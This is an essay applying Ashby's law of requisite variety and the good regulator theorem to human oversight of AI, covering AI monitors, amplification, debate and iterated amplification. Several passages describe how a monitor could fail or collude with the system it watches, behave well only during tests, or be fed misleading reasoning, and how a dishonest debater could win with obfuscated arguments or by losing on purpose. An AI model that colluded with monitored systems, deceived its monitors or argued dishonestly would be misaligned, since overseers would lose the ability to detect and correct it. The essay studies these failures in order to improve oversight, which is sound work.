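# Using AI monitors and AI assistants to raise the variety of human overseers

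## Variety and why human overseers run short of it

People who deploy capable AI systems usually want a person to notice when a system does something harmful or mistaken, and to correct or stop it. As these systems take on more work, do it faster and move into subjects that few people understand, human overseers fall behind, and developers have begun to hand part of the oversight to other AI systems. A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, describes how much a controller must be able to do to succeed. It provides a fairly exact way to describe what human overseers lack, and so what an AI helper would have to supply.

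OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that work on a task by themselves, using tools and sending each other messages) solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in about 88 hours. That makes at most about 880,000 agent-hours, because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems partway through. One person who watched the agents in turn, at the pace at which they worked and for 2,000 hours a year, would need up to 440 years. But a person could not keep up with even one agent. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) on the problem, or roughly 40 a second for each agent, and people read four or five words a second. OpenAI reports that it kept monitoring and isolation in place at all times, but this monitoring cannot have consisted of a person reading everything.

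### Ashby's table game

The theorem comes from the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and uses four terms. A disturbance is anything that threatens to push a quantity people care about out of its acceptable range, as a gust of wind does to an aircraft. A regulator is whatever acts to keep that quantity in range, such as an autopilot. The outcome is the state that results from the disturbance and the regulator's response together. Variety is the number of distinguishable states or responses something has, often measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of that number, so four states are two bits. In AI oversight, the disturbances are the things the AI system might do, the regulator is the human overseer and any tools they use, and the outcomes are what then happens in the world.

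A good regulator stops the variety of the disturbances from reaching the outcomes. Ashby gives the example of a buyer choosing between two heated water-baths by their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the heat and cold it was exposed to.

To find out how much a regulator needs for this, Ashby set up a game between two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator. D picks a row of a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where they cross is the outcome. R wants an *a*.

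| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* or *c*. But if R has to play the same column every time, D alone determines the outcome.

The general result applies to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column, so two different disturbances that meet the same response always end differently. Suppose such a table has *r* rows and *c* columns, and R has chosen one response to each row. A given outcome can appear at most once in each column, so it can occur at most *c* times among R's choices. Those choices must therefore produce at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby's example has nine rows and three columns. R gets the same outcome in the first three rows by using each column once, and the fourth row then brings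 a new outcome because no column is left that could repeat the first. R must therefore produce at least three outcomes. In Ashby's table the best R can do is five, because several of the rows have no outcome in common.

With varieties in logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

Ashby condensed the law of requisite variety into the phrase "only variety can destroy variety". If an overseer faces 64 kinds of disturbance (6 bits) and has 8 responses (3 bits), at least 3 bits of variety remain in the outcomes. That means at least 8 different kinds of outcome, however well the overseer chooses. With 16 responses the minimum falls to 4 kinds, and the overseer needs 64 responses to bring it down to one.

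When some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy (the average uncertainty about a quantity, in bits) replaces the count as the measure of variety. The entropy of the outcomes is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the entropy of the regulator's responses. It can equal this minimum only if each disturbance fully determines the response.

Ashby read the law as a limit on communication. A regulator can remove only as much disturbance as the information it can carry from the disturbance to the response. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, or ten million in total. Ten signallers send him reports for eight hours a day, each at 60 letters a minute and 2 bits a letter, which gives him 576,000 bits. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day, or 360,000 bits. Whatever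 his talent as a general, the enemy's variety is about 17 times what he can receive in reports and about 28 times what he can send in orders.

### Which differences an overseer has to match

The law of requisite variety does not require an overseer to match everything a system can do. If it did, human oversight of a capable AI system would be hopeless, and so would most other regulation. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the version of the law requiring a regulator's variety to be "equal to or larger" than that of the disturbances does not hold in general. For example, a bacterium has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposed scheme for controlling companies' AI agents, comes close to the mistaken reading when it requires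 the variety of a regulator's responses to match that of the disturbances it must absorb.

The slogan goes wrong by forgetting a condition. The rule that no outcome appears twice in a column served to make R's game hard, and Ashby relaxed it soon after proving the theorem. Suppose instead that each outcome appears *k* times in a column, so that *k* different disturbances, met with the same response, all end in the same place. One outcome can then cover *k* times as many rows, and the law becomes

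V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log *k* − V(regulator)

In the example with 64 disturbances and 8 responses, a *k* of 4 removes 2 more bits, so at least two kinds of outcome remain. With a *k* of 8 the minimum is one, so 8 responses may be enough for 64 disturbances. An overseer needs different responses only for disturbances that would otherwise lead to different results. The overseer also doesn't have to reach a single result, because Ashby's regulator succeeds whenever the outcome is within an acceptable set.

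Some of this reduction comes from barriers. Ashby contrasted the tortoise, whose shell leaves it almost unharmed by all sorts of bites and blows, with the fencer, who has to see each thrust coming and parry it. Isolating AI agents from outside networks works like the shell. If the isolation holds, all the different attempts to send data out fail, and nobody has to tell them apart. Human overseers are needed for whatever gets past the barriers, and like the fencer, they have to recognize each threat and respond to it.

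How much variety an overseer needs depends on which outcomes they care about. Someone who only wants to know whether the Navier–Stokes result is true can ignore nearly all of the 130 billion tokens, especially since a computer can check one version of the proof. But checking whether any of the 10,000 agents tried to get round its restrictions means ignoring very little, because the evidence might be in a single message. Most safety questions are of this second kind, and the list of outcomes to worry about is never complete. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that the people who design a control system may not know beforehand all the variety it will have to meet.

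Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, also criticized the law itself, calling it a limited tautology and warning that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good controller designs. Ashby would have agreed with much of this. He described the theorem as a statement about how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, which does not depend on experiment. The law alone therefore cannot show that human oversight fails in any particular case, because somebody has to fill in the table first, and nobody can list the rows for a large group of AI agents. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue about audits of AI agents, but it refers only to the variety "that must be compensated" and describes its argument as a qualitative application, not a proof. Used this way, the law is a guide to where an overseer's variety runs out.

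### Three shortages

Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety, what a control system could do, and effective variety, what it will do in operation. They hold that the law of requisite variety concerns effective variety. The distinction fits human overseers well, because they can in principle inspect and stop anything but in practice run short of time, expertise and information.

**Volume and speed.** During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, eight or nine every second, day and night. A regulator that senses or acts too slowly fails even if it is otherwise capable. Chin and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that measures a room's temperature once a year. An audit has the same weakness, as *From Runtime Records* observes, because it happens once while the agents keep producing new behaviour.

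Reviewing an agent's work afterwards gives people more time, but it comes too late for actions that nobody can undo. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists emails to outsiders, financial transactions, changes to live databases and releases of new code as examples. Approval in real time creates a bottleneck, which gives an organisation a reason to put fewer actions before a person. The paper proposes software that works out which of an agent's planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and lets the others proceed. This reduces the waiting, but the person still has as many decisions to make.

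Under that kind of load, people start to approve everything. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a study of the roles people play around AI systems, argues that having to click "approve" for every decision does not make someone an overseer if they do it without real judgment. The law of requisite variety leads to the same conclusion. A reviewer who can approve or refuse has one bit of intrinsic variety per decision, but one who always approves uses only one response, and so has zero bits of effective variety and regulates nothing.

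**Expertise.** Even with unlimited time, a person may be unable to tell a sound answer from an unsound one, and two answers that the overseer cannot tell apart count as one in the overseer's variety. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. European law takes much of this capability for granted. Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act, as summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it, and to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestions.

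Trained professionals are also prone to automation bias. The same paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. An overseer who checks work beyond his or her competence is in a worse position than these clinicians, who were working in their own field on a task with a correct answer.

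**Access to information.** In Ashby's game, R sees D's move before answering, but human overseers often have to answer without seeing the move. An AI system's reasons may not be logged, or the decisive step may lie in an exchange between agents that nobody recorded. *The CASE Framework* reports that an initiative on standards for AI agents, led by the US standards agency NIST, counts opaque decision chains among the defining difficulties of such systems, along with "the practical impossibility of unaided real-time human oversight". Keeping records solves only part of the problem. *From Runtime Records* argues that a record, however long, cannot serve as a regulator's means of sensing if nobody can read the relevant fact from it.

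The shortages need different solutions. A company that hires a hundred more reviewers gains time but no expertise. If it replaces them with specialists, the specialists still cannot judge what is missing from the logs.

### Three kinds of help

The three remedies that follow all add variety from a source outside the person, which Ashby's theory of amplification allows.

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another system's actions, outputs or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. It can read about as fast as the other system writes, so it mainly relieves human overseers' shortage of time. People then look only at what it flags, so they will probably never see what it misses. It also cannot read what nobody logged.

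In assisted oversight, a person still makes the decision, but an AI helps by offering critiques or suggestions, or by breaking the task into pieces small enough to judge. This help is meant to make up for expertise the person lacks. The approach comes from research on scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, which looks for methods that would let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system.

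Developers can use a trusted model, one that its users have reason to believe will not work against them, to check an untrusted system, one whose good behaviour they cannot assume. The trusted model is usually the weaker of the two. If the capability gap, the difference in their ability at the task, is wide, the trusted model may give the human overseer plenty of speed but very little expertise.

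## How a regulator can be amplified, and when that is circular

An amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot of it. In the last chapter of his 1956 book, Ashby asked whether anyone could build an amplifier for regulation, starting with the example of a crane. The driver's effort only moves the switchgear, while coal or oil supplies the power to lift the load. Ashby called this supplementation. A few amplifiers, such as the lens of a film projector, enlarge what they receive, but most use a small input to control a large supply from somewhere else. In Ashby's simplest example, a boy moves heavy weights by getting his father to lift them.

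The crane obeys conservation of energy because it works in two stages and energy is conserved in each. Ashby treated regulation in the same way. The law of requisite variety rules out direct magnification, so an overseer with 3 bits of variety cannot turn them into 6 by trying harder. But the overseer can use those 3 bits to choose, build or adjust a second regulator that has more variety.

### A thermostat and twenty mechanics

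Suppose someone has to keep a water bath at a fixed temperature, and the bath needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a one-bit choice between warming and cooling, so a year's work comes to 36,500 bits. Ashby supposes that the same person could make a thermostat for 1,000 bits, the amount of selection needed to get the right parts and design. The thermostat then makes the year's 36,500 corrections, so the person gets about 36 times as much regulation as they put in.

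That ratio grows the longer the thermostat runs, because the disturbances repeat. Over two years the same 1,000 bits yield 73,000 corrections, a ratio of 73, provided the thermostat keeps working. Ashby's water bath faces only three disturbances: a cold draught, sunshine, and a cold object dropped into it. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 400 disturbances, yet a machine with three correct responses can deal with all of them. An AI monitor gains in this way only to the extent that misbehaviour repeats. If it can recognise one way of leaking a password, it can deal with the next million attempts of that kind with little extra human effort, but it can still miss the first attempt of another kind.

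Ashby's other main example has twenty men who must keep two thousand rooms at a steady temperature and humidity. If each room needed as many corrections as the water bath, each man would have to make 10,000 a day, or about one every nine seconds around the clock. But the men may manage if they become mechanics and maintain air-conditioners that regulate the rooms. Ashby added that a doctor who keeps the mechanics healthy could claim to regulate the rooms at a third level.

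The extra capacity in this example has two sources. The people who designed and manufactured the conditioners made many choices that the mechanics never have to make. Each conditioner also measures the air in its room directly, so this information never passes through a mechanic. The mechanics' own capacity has not grown, and the law still limits what they can do with it. An AI monitor draws on similar sources. Its design comes from its developers and training data, and it reads the other system's output directly, including whatever its human overseers have no time to read.

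In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", an essay collected in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer could. He gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows two, Brown and Green. The man chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 others in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection of the same plumber.

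This answers the objection, but the man in the example has an advantage that an overseer of AI may lack. He learns within a minute whether his secretary picked the right number, because he hears whether Green answers. Ashby advised the designers of amplifying regulators to remember that they were only drawing on another source, and the users to forget it. A crane driver can safely forget, since anyone can see when a crane fails to lift its load. But an AI monitor that fails may report nothing, just as a working monitor does when nothing is wrong.

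### The regress, and where it stops

Making a regulator is an act of regulation, because the maker has to arrive at the right machine instead of a wrong one. A regulator therefore needs a maker that is already a regulator, which needs a maker in turn. Ashby thought this regress did not make his position absurd, because natural selection has favoured regulators throughout the earth's long history, and some of those that survived now make others.

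A regulator can also have more capacity than its maker. Ashby's example is the mammalian brain. Genes have too little capacity to specify every response an animal will need, so they build basic regulators in the embryo's brain. After birth, these develop the cerebral cortex into a much better regulator, and the environment supplies much of the detail. Ashby ended by asking whether people could do the same on purpose and build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

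Ashby's reply explains how the world can contain good regulators at all. Someone who installs an AI monitor also needs to know whether that particular monitor is good, and its origins don't settle that. Natural selection gives some assurance that organisms regulate well, because those that regulated badly tended to die, but only against the kinds of disturbance their ancestors met and only for the goal of survival. Developers select an AI monitor by training and testing it. If nobody tests for some kind of misbehaviour, a monitor that misses it passes as easily as one that would catch it.

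Ashby mentioned in passing that a regulator has a different goal from the regulator that made it. The difference is harmless in his examples, as when a mechanic wants a working air conditioner and the air conditioner holds a temperature. With an AI monitor, somebody has to check, among other things, whether what it pursues differs from what its developers wanted.

Ashby dealt with the regress of making, but there is also a regress of checking. It begins when people use an AI monitor because they cannot assume that an AI system behaves well. Somebody then has to check the monitor, and if another AI does that, the same doubt applies to it. Natural selection does not end this regress. Only a check that does not depend on AI systems behaving well can end it, just as a thermometer on the wall checks the air-conditioners without depending on them. Without such a check the amplification is circular,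 because the monitor is reliable only if AI systems behave well, which is what it is supposed to check.

### Three conditions for an AI amplifier

Ashby did not say when an amplifier deserves trust. But his thermostats and air-conditioners have features that an AI monitor may lack, and these suggest three conditions under which an AI amplifier is not circular:

1. Checking the amplifier is easier than doing its work.
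2. The amplifier's failures are not the failures of the system it watches.
3. The amplifier does not act in concert with that system.

These three conditions are an inference from his theory, not part of it. Only the condition about failures has a near counterpart in his text, a passage about random choice. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree, and an amplifier that meets all three may still be bad.

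Ashby's practical man compares the effort of making a machine with the effort of doing the job himself. For an overseer, the comparison should also include the effort of checking the machine. If checking one of the thermostat's corrections takes as much effort as making it, someone who checks all 36,500 gains nothing and wastes the 1,000 bits that went into building it. Checking a random one in a hundred adds only 365 bits and leaves a ratio of about 27. That sample will expose a thermostat that is wrong a tenth of the time. But if a single correction in the year is disastrous, the sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing it.

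A check that takes little effort usually covers only the result, not the steps that led to it. Ashby's essay describes the Homeostat, a machine he built from four boxes of components that all act on one another. It tries random settings, from about 300,000, until four needles come to rest at their central positions. Ashby did not have to know which settings would work, because he had built a test that rejected the others. The weakness is that the machine stops at any setting that passes. Ashby proposed using this method on an economy, with fewer than ten violent crimes a week as one of the conditions. Such a search might also stop at an arrangement in which the police merely record fewer crimes.

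Checking also takes far fewer tests when the overseer can rule out many possibilities at once. Ashby imagines a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would be hopeless, but halving the set once a second would find the atom in just over four minutes. Each halving requires a reliable answer about which half contains the atom. A machine can provide such answers when its parts work independently. A machine with 50 inputs of 25 values each has about 10⁷⁰ possible settings, but if each input governs its own part, an engineer who can test the parts one by one needs at most 1,250 trials. Thousands of agents that constantly exchange messages are harder to separate into parts that can be tested independently.

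Ashby described supplementation by chance, as when someone narrows a decision to two options and tosses a coin. He held that randomness lies in a source's relation to the main system, not in the source itself. The digits of π are completely determined, yet they can serve as random numbers in a farming experiment because they probably have nothing to do with the plots. Yesterday's price of a gold share could also supply random numbers for an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not for a study of the financial system.

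A monitor's independence is also relative to a particular AI system, so a monitor may be independent of one model but not of another. The rule needs a change to fit monitoring, because a coin flip is uncorrelated with an AI system but would make a useless monitor. A monitor's verdicts should depend closely on what the system does, and only the monitor's mistakes should be unrelated to the system's mistakes.

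A monitor can miss far more of a system's errors when the two tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose a system gets 100 tasks in 10,000 wrong, and a monitor misjudges 1,000 of the 10,000. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, the monitor will let through about 10 of the system's errors. If the system's errors all fall among the tasks that the monitor misjudges, it will let through all 100. The monitor is 90 per cent accurate in both cases, so the overseer cannot tell them apart from its overall accuracy. *The CASE Framework* calls this danger monoculture risk, meaning that agents that look independent can fail together because they share a base model.

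**The monitor must not cooperate with the system it monitors.** Two systems can make different mistakes and still cooperate against their overseer. Ashby's account of supplementation did not have to deal with this, because an air-conditioner cannot cooperate with the weather. Suppose that in his table game the disturbances have 6 bits of variety, a person has 3, a monitor has another 3, and no outcome appears twice in a column. If the person and the monitor work together, the minimum variety of outcomes is zero. If the monitor withholds what it detects, the minimum is 3 bits. If it helps the monitored system by adding 3 independent bits to the disturbances, the minimum is 6 bits, and the overseer would have done better without it.

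Accuracy tests cannot rule this out, because a monitor that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. Overseers can keep the two systems from communicating, or use a trusted model. But according to Chin and colleagues, there is often a trade-off between a subordinate system's variety and how closely its goals match those of the system above it. If a delivery company gave its drivers unlimited discretion, they would handle surprises better but have more ways to act against the company's interests. Strict rules would reverse both effects. Similarly, a monitor that follows a short list of rules is easier to keep aligned, but an untrusted system can more easily find something the list does not cover.

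### Whether a monitor has to resemble what it monitors

One obvious way to get a monitor that can anticipate an AI system is to use another copy of the same model, but then the two would share many of their failures. A famous theorem appears to make this dilemma unavoidable. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system that produces events *S* with fixed probabilities and a regulator that answers with events *R*. The two together determine the outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of *Z*, the uncertainty about the outcome, as small as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping

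h: S → R

so that each event in the system has exactly one response.

To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator sometimes gives one response to an event and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal. For example, two outcomes at 50 per cent each have an entropy of 1 bit, while at 60 and 40 per cent they have 0.97 bits. But an optimal regulator has already reached the minimum entropy, so the supposition is false. All its responses to an event therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without loss.

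In this sense, a "model" is a list of responses. The winning strategy in Ashby's table game is a model of the opponent, although it contains nothing about how the opponent decides. Many events may also share a single response, so a smoke alarm could count as a model of a building. Conant and Ashby add that regulators that are not models can be just as successful, and are merely "unnecessarily complex".

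The mathematics therefore supports a much weaker claim than the title makes. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator which copies its input to its output would qualify as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state. He extended the result to imperfect knowledge for regulators that maximise expected utility, but was unsure whether it also held for those that minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later proved a version for that case.

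Wentworth also works out when a regulator must build an internal model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions, and it receives information in two rounds, so it must carry something over from the first round to the second while storing as little as possible. The second round can also set it many different tasks, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the regulator has to store exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it saw in the first round. A monitor that reads a long record before it knows what to look for comes fairly close to this description, but one that watches for a single forbidden action does not. In either case, a monitor with a different design and different training could store the same probabilities.

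A more recent theorem, from *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), drops most of the assumptions. It starts with an agent, its environment and a set of good states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. The agent is a good regulator if there is a group of good states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. An observer can then always describe the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them from what it senses. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent. The definition also doesn't cover what happens if the agent starts outside the group.

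Some writers on AI oversight nevertheless take the 1970 title literally. Chin and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that a decision-maker must have a good model of its environment, and *The CASE Framework* reads it as requiring every good regulator to contain a model. Conant and Ashby did not prove this, though it may be sensible advice for anyone who designs a monitor. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* more carefully applies the theorem only to supervisors that can affect what happens next, which excludes audits after the fact, and notes that the theorem does not specify what the model should contain. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) questions whether the theorem is immediately useful for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

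So the theorem gives no reason for monitors to resemble the systems they watch. If developers build monitors from the same models, it is because those models are capable and already available, and they could choose others.

Conant and Ashby's paper also contains a distinction that is probably more useful for monitoring than the theorem. An error-controlled regulator detects a disturbance only through its effect on the system, so it can't respond until some error has occurred and can never remove all the variation. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself. A cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools, but its skin also senses icy air, so the cow starts to warm itself before its blood has cooled. A monitor that reads only what an AI agent has already done is error-controlled. Reading the agent's plans or reasoning would let it act sooner, but the agent under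 suspicion writes those plans and so can influence what the monitor sees, which the icy air can't do to the cow's skin.

### What the law shows about AI

A pessimistic argument from the law of requisite variety holds that people must greatly raise the rate at which they take in information and make decisions, or give up control of AI. It generously assumes that the AI system reports truthfully, identifies every possible problem and asks people whenever it is unsure what they would want. But people think at a limited speed. If the number of questions grows with the system, people will eventually fall behind and lose control, even though the system's goal is to keep them in control.

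This argument depends on whether the number of questions keeps growing. The number of important decisions might stay level, though that would take a great deal of luck. People might also convey what they want once, in a finite message, and never need to add to it, as in the example of Ashby's thermostat, with 1,000 bits at the start and none afterwards.

Ashby also suggested that a regulator that cannot increase its capacity should look for constraints. Disturbances often vary less than they seem to, because their components depend on one another. Ten warning signs that can each be present or absent make 1,024 combinations, or 10 bits, but if they always appear together, an overseer has to handle only one bit. If looking for constraints fails, the regulator can lower its standards or choose what to neglect, as an ecologist might decide to control outbreaks of a disease but not its spread.

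The law therefore allows people to keep control without increasing their own capacity, by relying on constraints in how AI systems behave or on amplifiers. But they need evidence that the constraints are real and that the amplifiers work, which the law does not provide.

Chin and colleagues also dispute what would count as losing control. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people could keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The number of AI decisions that a person approves would then be a poor measure of control. But their distinction between intrinsic and effective variety implies a limit on what a monitor can add. If a monitor sorts behaviour into 1,024 kinds (10 bits) and passes the result to someone who can only let the system continue or stop it, the effective variety of the two together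 is one bit per decision.

None of these arguments measures the variety of a real AI system or of its overseers. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* treats the law and the good regulator theorem only as support for a conclusion that it reaches by other means. *The CASE Framework* aims for more. It criticises earlier applications to AI for being only qualitative and proposes a condition that auditors could test:

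human variety × amplification gain ≥ peak variety of the agents' behaviour

Auditors trying to apply this would again be unable to list everything that a large group of agents might do. The gain is also hard to determine, since even the thermostat's gain doubled in its second year. The formula treats amplification as a multiple of the capacity people already have, but in Ashby's account the extra capacity comes from somewhere else, so it may have faults of its own. The inequality can hold even if the amplifier is wrong, and a company could satisfy it by having a thousand copies of a model watch the original.

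## Proofs that a weak judge can check a strong system

A company that uses a thousand copies of a model to monitor the original must trust the copies. Research on interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science, suggests that an overseer can sometimes do without that trust. Its theorems establish when a checker of limited ability can reach the right answer by questioning a far more powerful party that may lie. These theorems apply to AI oversight if AI systems and human judges satisfy their assumptions, which is still an open question.

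### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a person. Each system answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. The person decides which system said the most useful true things. One system can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a point small enough for the judge to decide, so the judge doesn't have to compare every destination or hear every consideration. If both debaters are good, Alice's lack of a further objection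 is evidence that none exists.

Irving and colleagues studied how far debate could extend what a judge can decide by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can answer some questions alone. If a single adviser gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can also decide the questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found, as with a completed sudoku. If two debaters play perfectly, it can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

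The extra reach comes from the opponent's replies. A lone adviser can show the judge that something exists, such as a legal move in a board game. To show that the move wins, somebody has to show that for every reply there is a good next move, and so on to the end of the game:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, Alice chooses x₀ and x₂, and Bob chooses x₁. The judge sees only one game, but if Bob plays perfectly and still loses, no other reply would have won.

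### Finding one wrong step in a million

Suppose Alice and Bob have both run a computation of 1,048,576 steps and report different results. The judge cannot repeat the whole computation but can carry out any single step. Alice states the computation's state at the halfway point. If Bob agrees, their dispute lies in the second half, and if he disagrees, it lies in the first. Alice then states the midpoint state of the disputed half, and they keep halving the disputed part in this way. Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a single step remains after 20 rounds. They agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it, so the judge carries it out and sees who is wrong.

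If Alice's result is wrong, lying about the midpoints doesn't help her, because an honest Bob can always choose a half that starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one, until he reaches a step she got wrong. If her result is right and she reports every midpoint correctly, Bob ends up disputing a correct step whichever halves he chooses.

Ashby's search for one atom in the visible universe uses the same halving, but a single lie about which half to keep would make the search fail. In a debate, the answers come from parties with something to gain, and the final step exposes the liar. Ashby also pointed out that halving requires a practical way to group the possibilities. A computation has one, because its state at the midpoint contains everything required to compute the second half, but an argument that weighs many kinds of evidence may not. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater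 could summarise the evidence and the other could challenge any part of the summary, but they are unsure whether this works when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which Alice writes down the result of every gate, or elementary operation, in a circuit. Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. With 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads 23 bits, 20 to identify the gate and 3 for its output and two inputs. However, the judge must already know how the circuit is wired, and the proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

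That last assumption is harmless for a million-step computation, which any computer can run, but not for the harder questions in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers up to 2ⁿ. Alice states the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob says which half she has wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left for the judge to test. When *n* is 1,000, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds. But the best counting method the paper cites takes roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps, so no real debater could know the count.

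Debate also depends on the judge and the debaters meeting several conditions. The judge must decide the final small point correctly, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may favour what they already believe. The debaters must be about equally able, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Developers can use two copies of one model, although the copies may overlook the same flaws. Training must bring both debaters close to perfect play, but it might get stuck in a cycle in which the debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then one of them starts lying again. Each debater must also try to win. If both preferred the same false answer, one could argue badly on purpose, and the judge would mistake this for an ordinary defeat.

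### Building up from easier questions

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, an AI training method that needs no opponent. A person who cannot answer a hard question splits it into easier ones, has the AI system answer those, and combines the answers. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. The improved system can help the person with an even harder question, and the cycle repeats.

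In theory, amplification can solve about the same range of problems as debate, because repeatedly splitting questions also covers PSPACE. The main difference is that in debate an opponent looks for errors and picks the weakest point, while in the basic form of amplification a person has to think of the right subquestions, which may be beyond anyone's ability. An undetected mistake in an easy answer can also enter the training data and affect the harder answers that depend on it. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on algorithmic tasks, where it learned complex behaviour efficiently.

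### Flaws that nobody can find

In the million-step example, Bob can find Alice's error because he can run the computation himself. But when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020).

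Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater can still argue that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but choosing the right one to attack, round after round, would amount to factoring the number.

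The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which any step they check is almost certainly fine. If one step in a million is false, checking 1,000 at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might spot the dishonest argument in the RSA example, because a proof that the quick test works looks very different from a search for factors, but they found no such difference in the physics debates.

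They also describe a general recipe for dishonest debaters. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues for that subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only conclusions that someone could verify with the debaters' resources. Such problems form a class called MA, for which someone can write a proof of manageable length that a judge can verify using random spot checks. Experts often have good reason to be confident even when they can't write such a proof for a layperson, because they rely on concepts and intuitions that come from experience. An AI system may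 know many things in the same way.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) work within this limit in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They require the debater who proposes an answer to write out the full reasoning in steps that a person could check, so the opponent can go through every step and point out any error. They prove that an honest debater can win with only slightly more work than the task itself requires, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgments, however long the task is. For instance, a human rater helping to train a model to draft contracts would read a few sentences of each contract, whether it was ten pages long or a thousand.

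In the model, human judgments may vary at random, but they define what is correct, so a mistake that people make consistently counts as correct. The debaters must also be able to predict what people would say. People give these judgments during training. Once the system is in use, its answer stands unless the opposing AI points out a flaw, so overseers depend on the opponent still behaving as it did in training.

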